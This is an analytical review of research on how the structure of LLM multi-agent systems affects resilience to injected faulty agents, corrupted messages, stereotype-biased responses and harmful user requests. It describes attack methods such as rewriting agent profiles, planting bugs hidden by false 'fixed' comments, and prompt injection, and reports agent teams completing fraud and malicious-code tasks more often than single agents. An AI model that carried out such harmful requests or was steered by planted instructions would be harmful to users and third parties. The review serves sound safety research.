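| MetaGPT | linear | engineer | 50.0 | 26.8 | 29.3 |
| Self-collaboration | linear | coder | 76.2 | 40.9 | 75.6 |
| Camel | flat | assistant | 62.2 | 29.3 | 42.7 |
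| SPP | flat | programmer | 65.2 | 34.8 | 28.7 |
| MAD | hierarchical | debater | 62.2 | 53.7 | 67.1 |
| AgentVerse | hierarchical | solver | 72.6 | 49.4 | 43.3 |

With bugs, MAD lost only 8.5 points. AgentVerse and MetaGPT each lost 23.2 points, which was 32% of AgentVerse's starting score and 46% of MetaGPT's. The two hierarchical systems, MAD and AgentVerse, did best as a pair, but their advantage in points comes mainly from MAD.

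The order changes with syntax errors, where the linear pair lost 10.7 points on average, the hierarchical pair 12.2 and the flat pair 28.0. Self-collaboration was almost unaffected because it runs the code through an external compiler, which catches syntax errors regardless of the communication graph. MAD scored higher with the errors than without them.

Whether flat or linear systems rank higher also depends on which results are averaged. Flat systems were more resilient over all tasks, but on programming with bugs they lost slightly more than linear ones, 31.7 points against 29.3. When only a fifth of the faulty agent's messages contained bugs, hierarchical systems lost 2.2 points, linear 2.7 and flat 7.6. The finding that hierarchical systems are the most resilient is better supported than the full ranking, because they came first at every rate of bugs that Huang and colleagues tried.

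### Which agent is faulty

In the main experiment, the faulty agent was always one that did the work. It was a debater in the debate, never the judge, and the solver in AgentVerse. This favours any structure with an important agent above the others, because that agent was never faulty.

Suppose an honest agent answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and a judge who hears two conflicting answers picks the right one 90% of the time. If one of the two debaters is always wrong, the debate succeeds only when the honest debater is right and the judge believes it, which has probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. A majority vote among three equal agents, one of them always wrong, succeeds only when both honest agents are right, which has probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. The debate therefore does better when the faulty agent is a debater, but it always fails when the judge is always wrong. If each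 of the three members is equally likely to be faulty, the debate succeeds 48% of the time on average, so the vote, which stays at 64%, is more resilient.

Huang and colleagues found something similar in the systems where they varied which agent was faulty. Rewriting the profile of Camel's user agent did more harm than rewriting the assistant's, and in MetaGPT a faulty product manager did more harm than a faulty engineer. The assistant's role is to follow instructions, so it is poorly placed to notice a bad one.

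They also tested AgentVerse with two faulty agents on the arithmetic questions. Altering the solver's messages alone lowered accuracy from 28% to 20%. Adding a faulty critic lowered it to 14%, and adding a faulty planner instead lowered it to 12%. The gap between the critic's and planner's effects was larger with rewritten profiles, where accuracy was 16% with a faulty solver, 14% with a faulty solver and critic, and 2% (one question out of 50) with a faulty solver and planner. This suggests that the planner had more influence than the critic, which is a little surprising because the critic gives the system's final output.

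### Changing resilience without changing the structure

Huang and colleagues tested a repair that provides the strongest evidence against attributing the result to structure. They added an instruction, which they call the Challenger, for each agent to check the message it receives for deliberate errors before doing its own work. In the linear Self-collaboration system with a faulty coder, this raised the programming score from 43.3 to 70.7 when the fault came from a rewritten profile and from 40.9 to 72.0 when it came from altered messages. The score without any fault was 76.2, so the instruction recovered 83% and 88% of the loss, respectively.

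The repair changed the wording without adding an agent or redrawing the graph, so the system is still labelled "linear". With altered messages, the repaired chain scored 72.0, about the same as AgentVerse without a fault (72.6) and far better than AgentVerse with one. The change of wording had a larger effect here than the difference between the average linear and the average hierarchical system.

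The comparison isn't entirely fair to AgentVerse, because the Challenger instruction includes a warning that a malicious agent is present, which no agent received in the main experiment. A hierarchical system might also have improved with that warning. If a verdict of "unsafe" sends work back to its author, the repair also adds a feedback loop that the chain diagram doesn't show. Still, a designer who knew only the structure label would have predicted a large loss, but the system's loss was small.

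A second repair, the Inspector, is an extra agent that intercepts every message and rewrites it if it finds errors. Unlike the first repair, it changes the structure, because it puts an agent that can overrule the sender on every link. Huang and colleagues tried the two repairs in two systems, Self-collaboration and Camel, where together they recovered up to 96.4% of the loss.

Faults also raised scores in some cases, mostly when Huang and colleagues altered messages instead of profiles. The largest gain was 12.1%, for the GPT-3.5 debate on text evaluation. They suggest that debaters running on the same model may repeat themselves, and that a strange message can stop the repetition. An obvious error may also prompt a review that finds other mistakes. In one conversation between the Camel agents, the Fibonacci code already contained an error, and AutoInject added another just below it. The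 user agent pointed out the new error, and the assistant corrected both.

Conversely, a false reassurance can hide an error. In another example, the agents spotted faulty code when it had no comments but accepted it when a comment falsely marked the bug as fixed. Huang and colleagues report that such comments could mislead all six systems. So whether an error spreads depends partly on how visible it is, and a structure that seems to resist obvious errors may not resist well-disguised ones.

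### A leader or a second answer

Huang and colleagues explain the hierarchical advantage by saying that a higher-level agent sees several versions of the answer from agents doing the same job, so it can choose another if one is bad. This explanation is sensible and fits the debate system, where the fault does not affect the second debater's code. In Camel, by contrast, the assistant writes all the code and AutoInject alters every message it sends. The user agent can object, but AutoInject alters the corrected version too.

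The explanation fits AgentVerse less well. Its critic's instructions for the arithmetic task present one solution to check, and on programming AgentVerse lost far more than the debate did. This difference between two systems labelled hierarchical is what one would expect if a second answer protected against faulty agents and a leader alone protected much less. But two systems aren't enough to confirm this, because the debate and AgentVerse also differ in their instructions, number of agents and procedure.

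"Hierarchical" covers both cases, and a flat system can have several versions of the answer too. An experiment to separate the two would need four systems:

| | One agent writes the answer | Several agents write full answers |
|---|---|---|
| With a leader | the leader assigns the task and checks the result | the leader picks the best answer |
| Without a leader | an equal reviews the result | the agents vote |

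All four should use the same model, the same number of model calls and, as far as possible, the same instructions. Each agent, including the leader, should take a turn being faulty. If authority protects a system, the top row should lose less than the bottom row, and if spare answers protect it, the right column should lose less than the left. Ideally, each of the four would be built in several ways so that the result doesn't depend on one set of instructions. Huang and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that they ran each system with its own roles and instructions, which mixes the effects of structure and wording. They hoped that using two systems per label would average some of this out.

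The appendix has one comparison closer to this design. Four GPT-3.5 agents answered the 50 arithmetic questions either as a star, with a leader coordinating three workers, or as a complete graph, in which all exchange answers. The star got 18 questions right without a fault, 15 with a rewritten profile and 14 with altered messages. The complete graph got 14, 10 and 8. Huang and colleagues take this to confirm that a leader stops errors from spreading. The star did lose fewer correct answers to faults, but the difference was one question for rewritten profiles and two for altered messages, which could easily be chance.

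Other models gave larger differences. With Llama 3.1 70B and rewritten profiles, the hierarchical systems lost 9.2 points, the flat ones 37.8 and the linear ones 61.9. (This 9.2 is unrelated to the 9.2% in the abstract.) With altered messages, the losses were 20.5, 40.2 and 35.1 points in the same order, so the flat systems lost the most. On the arithmetic questions with o1-mini, an early reasoning model, the hierarchical systems lost 18 points with rewritten profiles and 4 with altered messages, while the linear systems lost up to 64. The hierarchical advantage is therefore not limited to GPT models, although these tests provide little evidence about whether other hierarchical systems would share it.

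### What later experiments found

The closest later test of structure alone is a small case study in *ResMAS* (2026) by Zhou, Liu and colleagues. They compared graphs with equal numbers of agents and links, so neither size nor density could explain the result. A hierarchical graph was more resilient than a centralized one under the same instructions. This supports the idea that the arrangement of links matters, but the centralized graph was star-like, and Huang and colleagues had treated the star as a kind of hierarchy. Rewriting agents' instructions with a single call to GPT-4o also increased resilience considerably.

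Zhou and colleagues also generated 30 random graphs and found that resilience generally rose with the number of agents and links. This seems at odds with the complete graph's poor performance in the arithmetic test. The attack experiments in *MESA* also suggest that more links improve resilience. In a customer-service scenario, an attack on one link succeeded about 35% of the time in a chain and 10% in a mesh, which has more routes for a correction. The scenario mattered about as much as the structure, since attacks in a debate succeeded only 7% of the time on average. *MESA* attributes this to debaters all seeing the question and being able to check one another, which again concerns what agents know rather than who leads.

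Linear systems do badly in most of these studies, so this half of the ranking has better support. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes *MAS-FIRE* (2026), an experiment by Jia and colleagues that compared three architectures under artificial faults. Those with a closed loop, in which later results can be used to correct earlier work, neutralized over 40% of the faults that harmed a linear pipeline. However, a feedback loop doesn't require a leader, and the repaired Self-collaboration system had already shown that checking can help a chain considerably.

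Hierarchies fare worse in two other studies, although neither uses the same kind of fault. *AgentCollabBench* (2026) tests, among other things, whether planted information survives as agents pass it on. Its main distinction is between graphs that deliver messages directly, such as the fully connected one, and graphs that relay them, which include both chains and branching trees. In *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), which disrupts messages instead of agents, flat systems did best and hierarchical ones failed about as often as sequential ones. None of these experiments reran the six original systems with newer models or moved the fault to the judge in the debate.

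## Lost and corrupted messages: an experiment in which flat systems did best

Even when every agent does its job correctly, a multi-agent system can fail if a message between agents arrives late, damaged or not at all. *When Messages Go Wrong*, from October 2026, studies the effects of such faults using more than 29,000 runs of three workflows. Under faults, the flat workflow completed 53.0% of its tasks, the sequential one 3.3% and the hierarchical one 3.2%. This seems to contradict the results of Huang and colleagues, who had ranked hierarchical systems first.

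### One extra link

The researchers built all three workflows in AutoGen:

- Sequential: a Planner passes the task to a Worker, which uses tools and collects evidence. A Verifier checks the evidence, and a Decision agent gives the answer (Planner → Worker → Verifier → Decision).
- Flat: the same four agents form the same chain, but the Worker also sends its evidence straight to the Decision agent.
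- Hierarchical: a Supervisor gives the task to a single Worker, receives the evidence back, checks it and decides.

The flat workflow is therefore the sequential one with an extra link, which raises the density from 0.5 to 0.67. The hierarchical workflow has only two agents, which are connected, so its density is 1. The densest graph did worst, although density means little with so few agents.

The 100 tasks come from five sets. Three use WebArena's simulated websites: an online shop, the shop's administration pages and a forum modelled on Reddit. The other two are SWE-bench, which has problems from real software projects, and TheAgentCompany, which imitates office work. Each workflow ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B, three times per task and condition.

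Faults could occur in the request for an action, the observation that comes back, or the handoff of the finished evidence. The main experiment used six types of fault. Five affected the handoff, where the evidence could be lost, late, incomplete, altered, or replaced by an outdated message. In the sixth, the request for an action was lost. A second set of runs directly compared faults at all three points.

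### The gap depends on where the fault strikes

The advantage of the flat workflow comes almost entirely from the handoff. The table gives its lead in percentage points over the other two workflows:

| Fault | Lead over sequential | Lead over hierarchical |
|---|---|---|
| Request not delivered | at most 0.5 | at most 0.5 |
| Observation not delivered | at most 0.7 | at most 0.7 |
| Observation altered | at most 0.3 | at most 0.3 |
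| Evidence not delivered | 66.5 | 66.6 |
| Evidence altered | 42.3 | 41.3 |

When the evidence does not reach the Verifier, the Decision agent still receives it through the direct link. In the matched comparison with the sequential workflow, this link turned 584 failed runs into successes and caused no successful run to fail. A fault at either of the earlier points occurs before the routes divide, so both routes lack the same information.

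The headline gap of about 50 points therefore depends on the mix of faults, and a different mix would change it even with the same workflows and models. Five of the six faults in the main experiment affected the handoff, compared with two of the five in the table, where the average lead over the sequential workflow is about 22 points.

The experiment's design also spared the direct link from faults. This link carries a copy of the evidence from before the fault, so a fault at the handoff damages only one of the two routes. The sequential and hierarchical workflows have no second route and, without added protection, no way to ask for the evidence again. Some tasks require both a correct answer and delivery of the expected evidence, so they fail by definition if the only copy of that evidence disappears. The near-zero scores of these two workflows therefore result partly from the test's design.

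### What a second route can and cannot save

Suppose that, with probability q, something goes wrong before the routes divide, and that each route then independently loses the evidence with probability p. A workflow with one route succeeds with probability (1 − q)(1 − p), and a workflow with two routes succeeds with probability (1 − q)(1 − p²).

| | One route | Two routes | Share of failures removed |
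|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1, q = 0 | 90% | 99% | 90% |
| p = 0.1, q = 0.3 | 63% | 69.3% | 17% |

The second link is equally reliable in both rows, but it helps much less if most faults happen upstream. It also helps less if the two routes tend to fail together, for example because they share a network connection.

Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, make the same point about duplicated agents, which cannot correct an error they all receive from an earlier stage. They add that the step that combines the copies can also fail. If it fails with probability v, and too many copies fail with probability f, the whole system fails with probability v + (1 − v)f. Adding copies therefore cannot reduce the system's failure probability below v.

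They studied three models that read official web pages about chemicals and listed the hazard statements, with each statement decided by majority vote. On substances with several statements, the best model failed in none of 70 runs, the middle one in 7 of 69 and the worst in 30 of 70. The vote failed in 1 of 70. It prevented most of the worst model's failures but was no better than using the best model alone. If the voting step itself had failed 5% of the time, the vote would have lost most of its advantage over the middle model.

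In the flat workflow, the Decision agent combines two messages. It uses the other message if one goes missing, but must choose between conflicting versions if one is altered. This may be why the flat workflow's lead is 66 points for missing evidence but only about 42 for altered evidence.

### Some workflows can look again

A workflow can also recover lost information by fetching it a second time. The shop administration tasks show this best. The table gives success rates when a message never arrives, for tasks that the same workflow completed without a fault:

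| Model | Workflow | Request lost | Observation lost | Evidence lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Sequential | 90.7% | 72.2% | 0% |
| | Hierarchical | 94.6% | 62.5% | 0% |
| | Flat | 87.0% | 75.9% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Sequential | 72.4% | 75.9% | 0% |
| | Hierarchical | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0% |
| | Flat | 75.0% | 78.6% | 96.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Sequential | 56.2% | 35.4% | 0% |
| | Hierarchical | 55.1% | 34.7% | 0% |
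| | Flat | 55.1% | 34.7% | 100% |

The Worker uses its tools in a loop in these tasks, so it may look at the page again after an observation goes missing. The researchers checked 110 DeepSeek runs of the sequential and hierarchical workflows. The Worker later received another table of data in 82 of them, and 74 of those runs succeeded. All 28 runs without a later table failed. The loop is over by the time of the evidence handoff, and none of the 110 runs that lost the evidence contained another tool call.

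In the forum, SWE-bench and TheAgentCompany tasks, the workflows could not recover this way. Every matched run failed when a request or an observation was lost, whatever the workflow.

Even the second route did not always help. When the evidence handoff failed in the online shop tasks, the flat workflow succeeded between 0% and 53.3% of the time, depending on the model. Its failure rates also varied widely with the kind of damage:

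| Tasks, flat workflow only | Failures with altered evidence | Failures with parts missing |
|---|---|---|
| Online shop | 99.6% | 53.0% |
| Forum | 66.7% | 97.7% |
| TheAgentCompany | 33.3% | 100% |
| SWE-bench | 3.1% | 100% |

Altered evidence almost always ruined the shop tasks but almost never the SWE-bench tasks, so a forecast based on the label "flat" would be badly wrong for at least one of them. The researchers attribute the SWE-bench failures to the requirement for explicit evidence, which a message with missing parts doesn't meet. This seems incomplete because the direct link should still have delivered the full evidence. Perhaps the Decision agent relied on the Verifier, which had already accepted the incomplete version.

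### Changing the model instead of the workflow

The researchers compared the benefits of adding the extra link and changing the model on 1,408 matched cases. Switching to the flat workflow recovered 19.3% to 27.0% of the failures, while changing the model recovered 0.2% to 4.5%.

The choice of model matters a great deal for resilience once the agents receive the evidence. Among tasks that succeeded without a fault, the flat workflow lost 36.8% with one model and 61.6% with another. The other two workflows lost about 97% with every model. No model can use evidence it never receives, and the workflows gave the agents few ways to ask for it again. Two of the three models are small, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, and the models ran on different services, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of model size.

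### The failures that remain are harder to see

A failure is silent if the workflow continues after the fault without rejecting the message, and then fails. Evidence that was late or entirely missing never caused silent failures, because the workflow detected that something was absent. Silent failures made up 76.2% of failures when parts of the evidence were missing and 26.3% when its content was altered.

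In one forum task, the Worker's message was well formed except that it lacked three required pieces of evidence, and the Verifier accepted it. The final answer was correct, but the run counted as a failure because the evidence was incomplete. The silent failures therefore include some runs with correct answers.

Most of the failures that the extra link prevented were visible ones. Out of every 100 faulted runs with complete records, the sequential workflow had about 77 visible failures and 18 silent ones, which raise no alarm, while the flat workflow had about 15 visible and 17 silent. The flat workflow therefore had far fewer failures overall, but 51.6% of them were silent, compared with 18.6% for the sequential workflow.

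### A chain that can ask again

Visible failures are also the ones that a simple protocol can repair. In a smaller test, the researchers added protection that resends lost messages, discards duplicates, and checks the evidence and fetches it again if something is wrong. The table gives the number of successful runs out of 18 when a fault corrupts the evidence:

| What the fault reaches | Sequential | Sequential, protected | Flat | Flat, protected |
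|---|---|---|---|---|
| First handoff only | 0 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| First handoff and repeat deliveries | 0 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| All routes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When a single handoff was corrupted, the protected chain did as well as the flat workflow, with no added link between agents. The flat workflow did better only when the fault also affected the repeat deliveries but not the direct link. Fetching the evidence again is also different from sending another copy, because a copy of corrupted evidence contains the same error.

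In *PANDA*, Laws and Nita-Rotaru (2026) gave star, chain and mesh teams the same recovery system. The agents check whether others are still responding, recruit backups in advance and plan around any that fail. All three structures completed every task under faults on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several pieces of information. A chain can evidently keep working after losing an agent, although completing a task does not mean answering it correctly.

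The effect of a delay also depends on the protocol. In *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026), delaying one model call by one second lengthened a simple planner–coder workflow by about 1.05 seconds on average. The same delay lengthened ChatDev runs by an average of 48 seconds and a median of about 14, although both systems would usually count as chains. Some of ChatDev's extra time may be ordinary variation between runs, since its agents hold long conversations that can differ each time.

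### Why the two rankings can both be right

In Huang and colleagues' hierarchical debate system, the judge could choose between two answers. The Supervisor in the newer experiment has authority but receives an answer from only one Worker, so evidence can reach it by only one path, as in the sequential workflow. This explains why the two workflows scored almost the same. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) makes the related point that adding branches to a larger tree provides no redundancy if the agents below a leader work on different subtasks.

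The flat systems have little in common either. The newer "flat" workflow sends work forward through fixed roles, so it is closer to a linear system with a shortcut under Huang and colleagues' definitions.

The faults differ as well. Huang and colleagues made an agent produce errors, whereas here the Worker does its job and the message goes wrong afterwards. Each kind of redundancy protects against a different fault:

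| Workflow, without resending | One message from a worker is lost | A worker's answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | fails | depends on the checker |
| Chain with a direct link | can succeed | both copies contain the error |
| Supervisor and one worker | fails | depends on the supervisor |
| Two workers and a judge | can succeed with the other answer | can succeed if the judge picks the other answer |

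Neither experiment tested every combination, so some of these entries are predictions. If they are correct, making the Worker faulty in the newer experiment should eliminate most of the flat workflow's lead, and losing one debater's message should do limited harm to a debate with a judge. The effect of both kinds of fault depends mainly on whether correct information can reach the deciding agent by a route that avoids the fault, and readers can't tell this from the labels "flat" and "hierarchical".

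Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, found that a system can be robust to one fault and fragile to another. They measured the share of originally successful tasks that still succeeded after a fault. MetaGPT scored over 90% when the researchers removed essential information, because later agents could retrieve it from a shared pool of messages. Camel, where two agents exchange messages in turn, scored about 67%, though on a different task. MetaGPT also scored over 93% under what Jia and colleagues call communication faults, but these were repeated, circular or misdirected messages, most of which the software filters out. When the researchers instructed agents to trust others without checking, MetaGPT's score fell to 0%.

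### Diagnosing failures from the structure

Knowing a system's structure might still help identify what went wrong in a run, even if it can't be used to predict how often the system will fail. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, also from October 2026, tests this on the logs of finished runs. A judge model reads a log and marks which of 14 types of failure occurred. The researchers then also give the same model the structure label, how often each failure type has occurred under that label, and a short description of the failures typical of that structure.

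They scored the judge with macro-F1, which ranges from 0 to 1. The score is high if the judge finds most failures and raises few false alarms, and it weights all 14 failure types equally. The main test used 851 logs from real systems. A second collection contained failures that the researchers had inserted themselves.

| Logs | Judge model | Log alone | With information about the structure |
|---|---|---|---|
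| Real systems | gpt-mini | 0.173 | 0.350 |
| Real systems | gpt-5.4 | 0.372 | 0.399 |
| Inserted failures | gpt-mini | 0.304 | 0.321 |
| Inserted failures | gpt-5.4 | 0.320 | 0.356 |

This comes closer to testing predictive value than most of the evidence so far, because it compares the same model with and without information about the structure. The information helped a lot in only one of the four rows. The researchers suggest that gpt-5.4 can infer much of the structure from the log, while the smaller model benefits from having it stated. The gains were measured with all three additions together, so they don't show what the label alone contributes.

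A more serious problem is that the 851 logs come from three systems, each with its own label: ChatDev is "layered", Magentic "centralized" and MetaGPT "shared message pool". Telling the judge the structure and its usual failures therefore amounts to telling it which system produced the log and how that system usually fails. The strong association the researchers report between structure and failure type (χ² = 409.9) could reflect differences in prompts, tools or tasks. The labels also vary between studies. Huang and colleagues call MetaGPT linear, and Jia and colleagues describe it as a hierarchical organization with a linear pipeline.

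A conventional classifier, trained on eight features of the topology and nine simple features of the log, scored 0.490, higher than either judge model. But when the researchers trained it on two of the systems and tested it on the third, its score fell to 0.226. This test changes both the system and the structure, so it can't show which caused the drop.

To separate structure from software framework, the researchers built four structures within one framework. They used these 408 runs to test whether a model could recognize the structure from the log, not whether the structure improved the diagnosis. Sonnet 4.6 was right 76.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. gpt-5.4 was right 77.5% of the time on a balanced sample of 40 of these runs and 93.8% of the time on logs from the three real systems. With ChatDev, it sometimes mistook the layered chain for a centralized system when the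 first agent coordinated more than the design intended.

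## Biased or malicious members in different structures

A biased agent's errors all lean in the same direction, so they are less likely to cancel out than random ones. Chataigner and colleagues measured how much biased agents influence the others in five structures of five agents each: fully connected, mesh, star, chain and cycle. A cycle is a chain whose last agent reports back to the first, which then decides. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) studies malicious users instead, and measures whether a team of ordinary agents carries out a user's harmful request.

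### One biased response

In the bias experiments, all five agents read the same short profile of a person and answered the same yes-or-no question. Depending on the dataset, the question was whether the person earns more than $50,000 (Adult), will reoffend within two years (COMPAS) or will return to hospital within 30 days (Diabetes). Chataigner and colleagues drew 1,000 people from each dataset, 250 for each combination of gender and correct answer. They used five Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 35 billion parameters and also ran the smallest, Qwen3-8B, in a mode that reasons before answering.

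The researchers made an agent biased by replacing one of its responses with "yes" for every man and "no" for every woman, justified by a crude stereotype. If the agent spoke again, it answered normally, and the researchers never replaced the final decision. The experiments therefore test a biased message more than a persistently biased member, which would decide every case by gender if it made the final decision.

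Because the sample is balanced, the biased answer is right exactly half the time. A system that always gave it would still score 50%, and accuracy changed little in most tests. The main measure is instead the share of decisions that differ between runs of the same system with and without the biased message. A second measure is the gap between men and women in how often the system answers "yes" when "yes" is correct.

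One, two or three biased agents out of five had little effect on fully connected and mesh networks. For Qwen3-8B, the model most influenced by the bias, four biased agents changed an average of 12% of decisions in the fully connected network and 10% in the mesh. The gender gap grew by at most 25 percentage points in the fully connected network, compared with up to 70 in the chain and 61 in the cycle.

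In the star, a biased first answer from the centre changed about 27% of the outer agents' decisions and 22% of the centre's own final ones. One to three biased outer agents had almost no effect. In the chain, the effect was generally larger the closer the biased agent was to the end. With the larger Gemma model, 17% of later decisions changed when the first agent was biased and 30% when the fourth was.

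### Majority votes and last words

The fully connected and mesh networks decide by majority vote, while the star, chain and cycle each rely on one designated agent. This alone could make the first two look more robust, because a vote can absorb a change that a designated agent would pass on. In one mesh test with Qwen3-8B, biased messages changed 10% of the agents' decisions but only 5% of the system's. (If five agents started out unanimous and each changed its answer independently 10% of the time, the majority would change less than 1% of the time. The agents must often have changed together or disagreed beforehand.)

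If all five agents in the chain voted, a biased agent might do the most harm at the beginning of the chain rather than the end. A biased first agent could still influence every later agent, but a biased fourth agent could no longer change the outcome when the first three agreed.

Chataigner and colleagues could test this without new runs by counting the votes of all five agents in each chain and taking a single agent's last answer in each fully connected network. If the ranking of structures stayed the same under both rules, the vote could not be its cause.

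The vote cannot explain the whole difference, because individual agents in the dense networks also changed their decisions less often. But the protocol differs here too. In the fully connected and mesh networks, every agent answers independently before reading anything, and it sees its own earlier answer when it updates. In the chain, every agent after the first reads someone else's answer before giving its own. The results for Qwen3-8B suggest that this matters:

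| Agent whose decisions changed | Biased agent | Had it already answered? | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 in the chain | agent 1 | no | about 25% |
| Agent 3 in the chain | agent 2 | no | 32% |
| Outer agents in the star | centre | no | about 27% |
| Centre of the star | all four outer agents | yes | about 13.5% |
| Agent 1 in the cycle | agent 5 | yes | about 14% |
| Agent 1 in the cycle | agent 4 | yes | 28% |

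One biased message swayed agents that had no answer of their own about twice as often as four biased messages swayed the centre of the star, which already had an answer. The exception is the cycle with a biased fourth agent, where agent 1 reads agent 5's response to the stereotype rather than the stereotype itself. Chataigner and colleagues suggest that a paraphrase is harder to recognize as biased. In a sample of the justifications, they found agents that explicitly rejected reasoning from gender but still reversed their decision, for example by dismissing a woman's education and capital gains as insufficient evidence.

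As a safeguard, they recommend that agents decide independently before exchanging any messages. A designer could add this step to a chain without changing its links. The experiment therefore supports only a narrower conclusion about structure, that a chain is easy to mislead if its agents read another answer before forming their own and the last agent decides. It doesn't show how much the sparse links contribute to this weakness.

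The vote does not affect two comparisons. The star uses the same aggregation rule whichever agent is biased, so the greater influence of its centre is an effect of position. The cycle and the chain both take their final decision from one agent, and the cycle's decision changed less often than the chain's for every biased position they share. But the cycle has an extra turn as well as an extra link, and that turn goes to an agent that has already answered.

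### Harmful requests to ordinary agents

*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* adapts three single-agent tests for teams. BrowserART has 100 harmful tasks in a web browser, such as fraud; OS-Harm has 44 on a desktop computer; and RedCode-Gen has 160 requests for malicious code. The researchers also gave the teams ordinary tasks of similar kinds. The 2026 programme of ICML, a machine-learning conference, lists the paper but doesn't specify whether it is a main-conference or workshop paper.

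To compare topologies, the researchers divided the work among four specialist agents. In the browser, one clicked, one filled in forms, one scrolled and one navigated. In the star, an orchestrator instructed them; in the chain, they acted in a fixed order; and in the mesh, any of them could delegate to any other. The researchers ran the whole study on GPT-4o and parts of it on five other models.

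They sorted each run into one of four outcomes: refusal before acting, refusal during execution, harmful action without completing the task, and completion. Their main measure is the share of harmful tasks completed. The table also includes runs with harmful actions that did not complete the task, since these matter for safety too.

| Tasks, with GPT-4o | Outcome | One agent | Star | Chain | Mesh |
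|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | completed | 10.0% | 31.0% | 16.0% | 7.0% |
| Browser | any harmful action | 24.0% | 53.0% | 41.0% | 18.0% |
| Code | completed | 9.4% | 17.5% | 42.5% | 20.6% |
| Code | any harmful action | 13.1% | 42.5% | 65.6% | 40.0% |
| Desktop | completed | 4.5% | 9.1% | 15.9% | 13.6% |
| Desktop | any harmful action | 22.7% | 15.9% | 22.7% | 20.5% |

When risk is measured by completed tasks, the star is the riskiest structure in the browser but the safest of the three teams on code and on the desktop. This is evidence that the safety ranking of structures depends on the environment.

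Some of these gaps are small. On code, the star completed 28 harmful tasks and the mesh 33, but the mesh is slightly safer if any harmful action counts. The researchers' spot-check of a tenth of the logs disagreed with the scores in 7% of cases, so gaps of this size mean little. On the desktop, the count ranges only from 2 of 44 tasks for one agent to 7 for the chain. The reversal between star and chain is much clearer. The star is worse by 15 points in the browser, the chain is worse by 25 points on code, and each gap has the same direction on both measures.

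### Changing the model

The ranking in the browser also depends on the model:

| Harmful browser tasks completed | One agent | Star | Chain | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10% | 31% | 16% | 7% |
| Qwen3-VL | 9% | 37% | 21% | 20% |
| Llama 70B | 27% | 35% | 26% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 3% | 0% | 0% |

The mesh is safest for GPT-4o but no safer than the star for Llama 70B. The three models that completed at most 2% of harmful tasks alone completed at most 5% in every structure. The single-agent rate therefore predicts a browser team's risk better than the structure label does, at least when that rate is very low. Structure matters more when the single-agent rate is higher. GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL both completed about three to four times as many harmful tasks in a star as alone.

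Results are somewhat consistent across models within an environment. On the desktop, the chain was the riskiest team for all three models tested, completing 19 of 132 harmful tasks, compared with 14 for the mesh and 9 for the star. On code, it was the riskiest for both models, although GPT-5.4 completed only two of the 160 harmful tasks. A label may therefore be more useful to a forecaster who already has results for that kind of task.

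### What else changed with the topology

The star has five agents, and the chain and mesh have four. The teams also differ in what their members see. In the star, specialists receive only the orchestrator's latest instruction, which may be a single harmless-looking step such as filling in a field. In the mesh, each agent can see the full goal. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* suggests that this is why the mesh refused more often in the browser.

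The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the orchestrator sees the full request too. With GPT-4o, a single agent refused 75% of harmful browser tasks before acting, while the star with four specialists refused only 45%. A planner that handed its plan to a single executor refused 90% to 94%. These planners all saw the same request, so something else must explain the difference, perhaps the wording of their instructions. Shared memory lets the specialists read the other agents' actions and reasoning, which should often reveal the goal. With shared memory, however, the star's completion rate rose from 31% to 33% in the browser and from 17.5% to 23.8% on code. In the mesh, the same change lowered the rate on code from 20.6% to 15.0%.

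Results can also vary more within one label than between labels. With GPT-4o in the browser, the star completed 5% of harmful tasks with one executor and 38% with two specialists. These two stars differ by 33 percentage points, while the star and the mesh with four specialists each differ by 24.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of multi-agent security, describes systems along eight dimensions, including protocol, state and oversight, and recommends that researchers comparing systems report which dimensions vary. Two systems with the same label can also differ in their safeguards on messages and tools. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested defences against malicious instructions planted in the messages and tool results that agents read. In a team of six agents, checks on messages and limits on each agent's tools reduced the attacks' success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. They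 also warn that attackers who adapt can defeat single defences more than 85% of the time.

### Security did not track performance

The same experiments show that a team can be better than a single agent at ordinary tasks but also easier to misuse. With GPT-4o in the browser, a single agent completed 92.9% of ordinary tasks and 10% of harmful ones. Star-structured teams with two to four specialists completed 95% to 98% of ordinary tasks and 27% to 38% of harmful ones.

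The ordinary browser tasks, though, are so easy that they barely distinguish the systems. There are only 42, so the difference between 92.9% and 97.6% is two tasks. GPT-4o failed almost all the ordinary desktop tasks, so those barely distinguish the systems either. The code results are more informative, because they show that two systems with similar ordinary scores can differ greatly in how many harmful requests they complete. The single agent solved 29 of 50 ordinary problems and the chain solved 28, but the chain completed 68 of the 160 harmful requests and the single agent only 15.

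Performance can also improve without much change in risk. When the browser mesh was given shared memory, its score on ordinary tasks rose from 81.0% to 97.6%, while its rate of harmful completions rose from 7% to 8%.

### Does a ranking survive a change of task, model or position?

Across the three datasets in the bias experiments, sequential networks usually changed more than dense ones, but the size of the effect varied widely. For Qwen3-8B, the chain's largest change was 44% on Diabetes, 41% on COMPAS and 15% on Adult. All three tasks require a yes-or-no judgement from a short profile, so they are a mild test of whether the ranking holds across tasks. Browsing and programming differ much more from each other, and the order of star and chain reversed between them.

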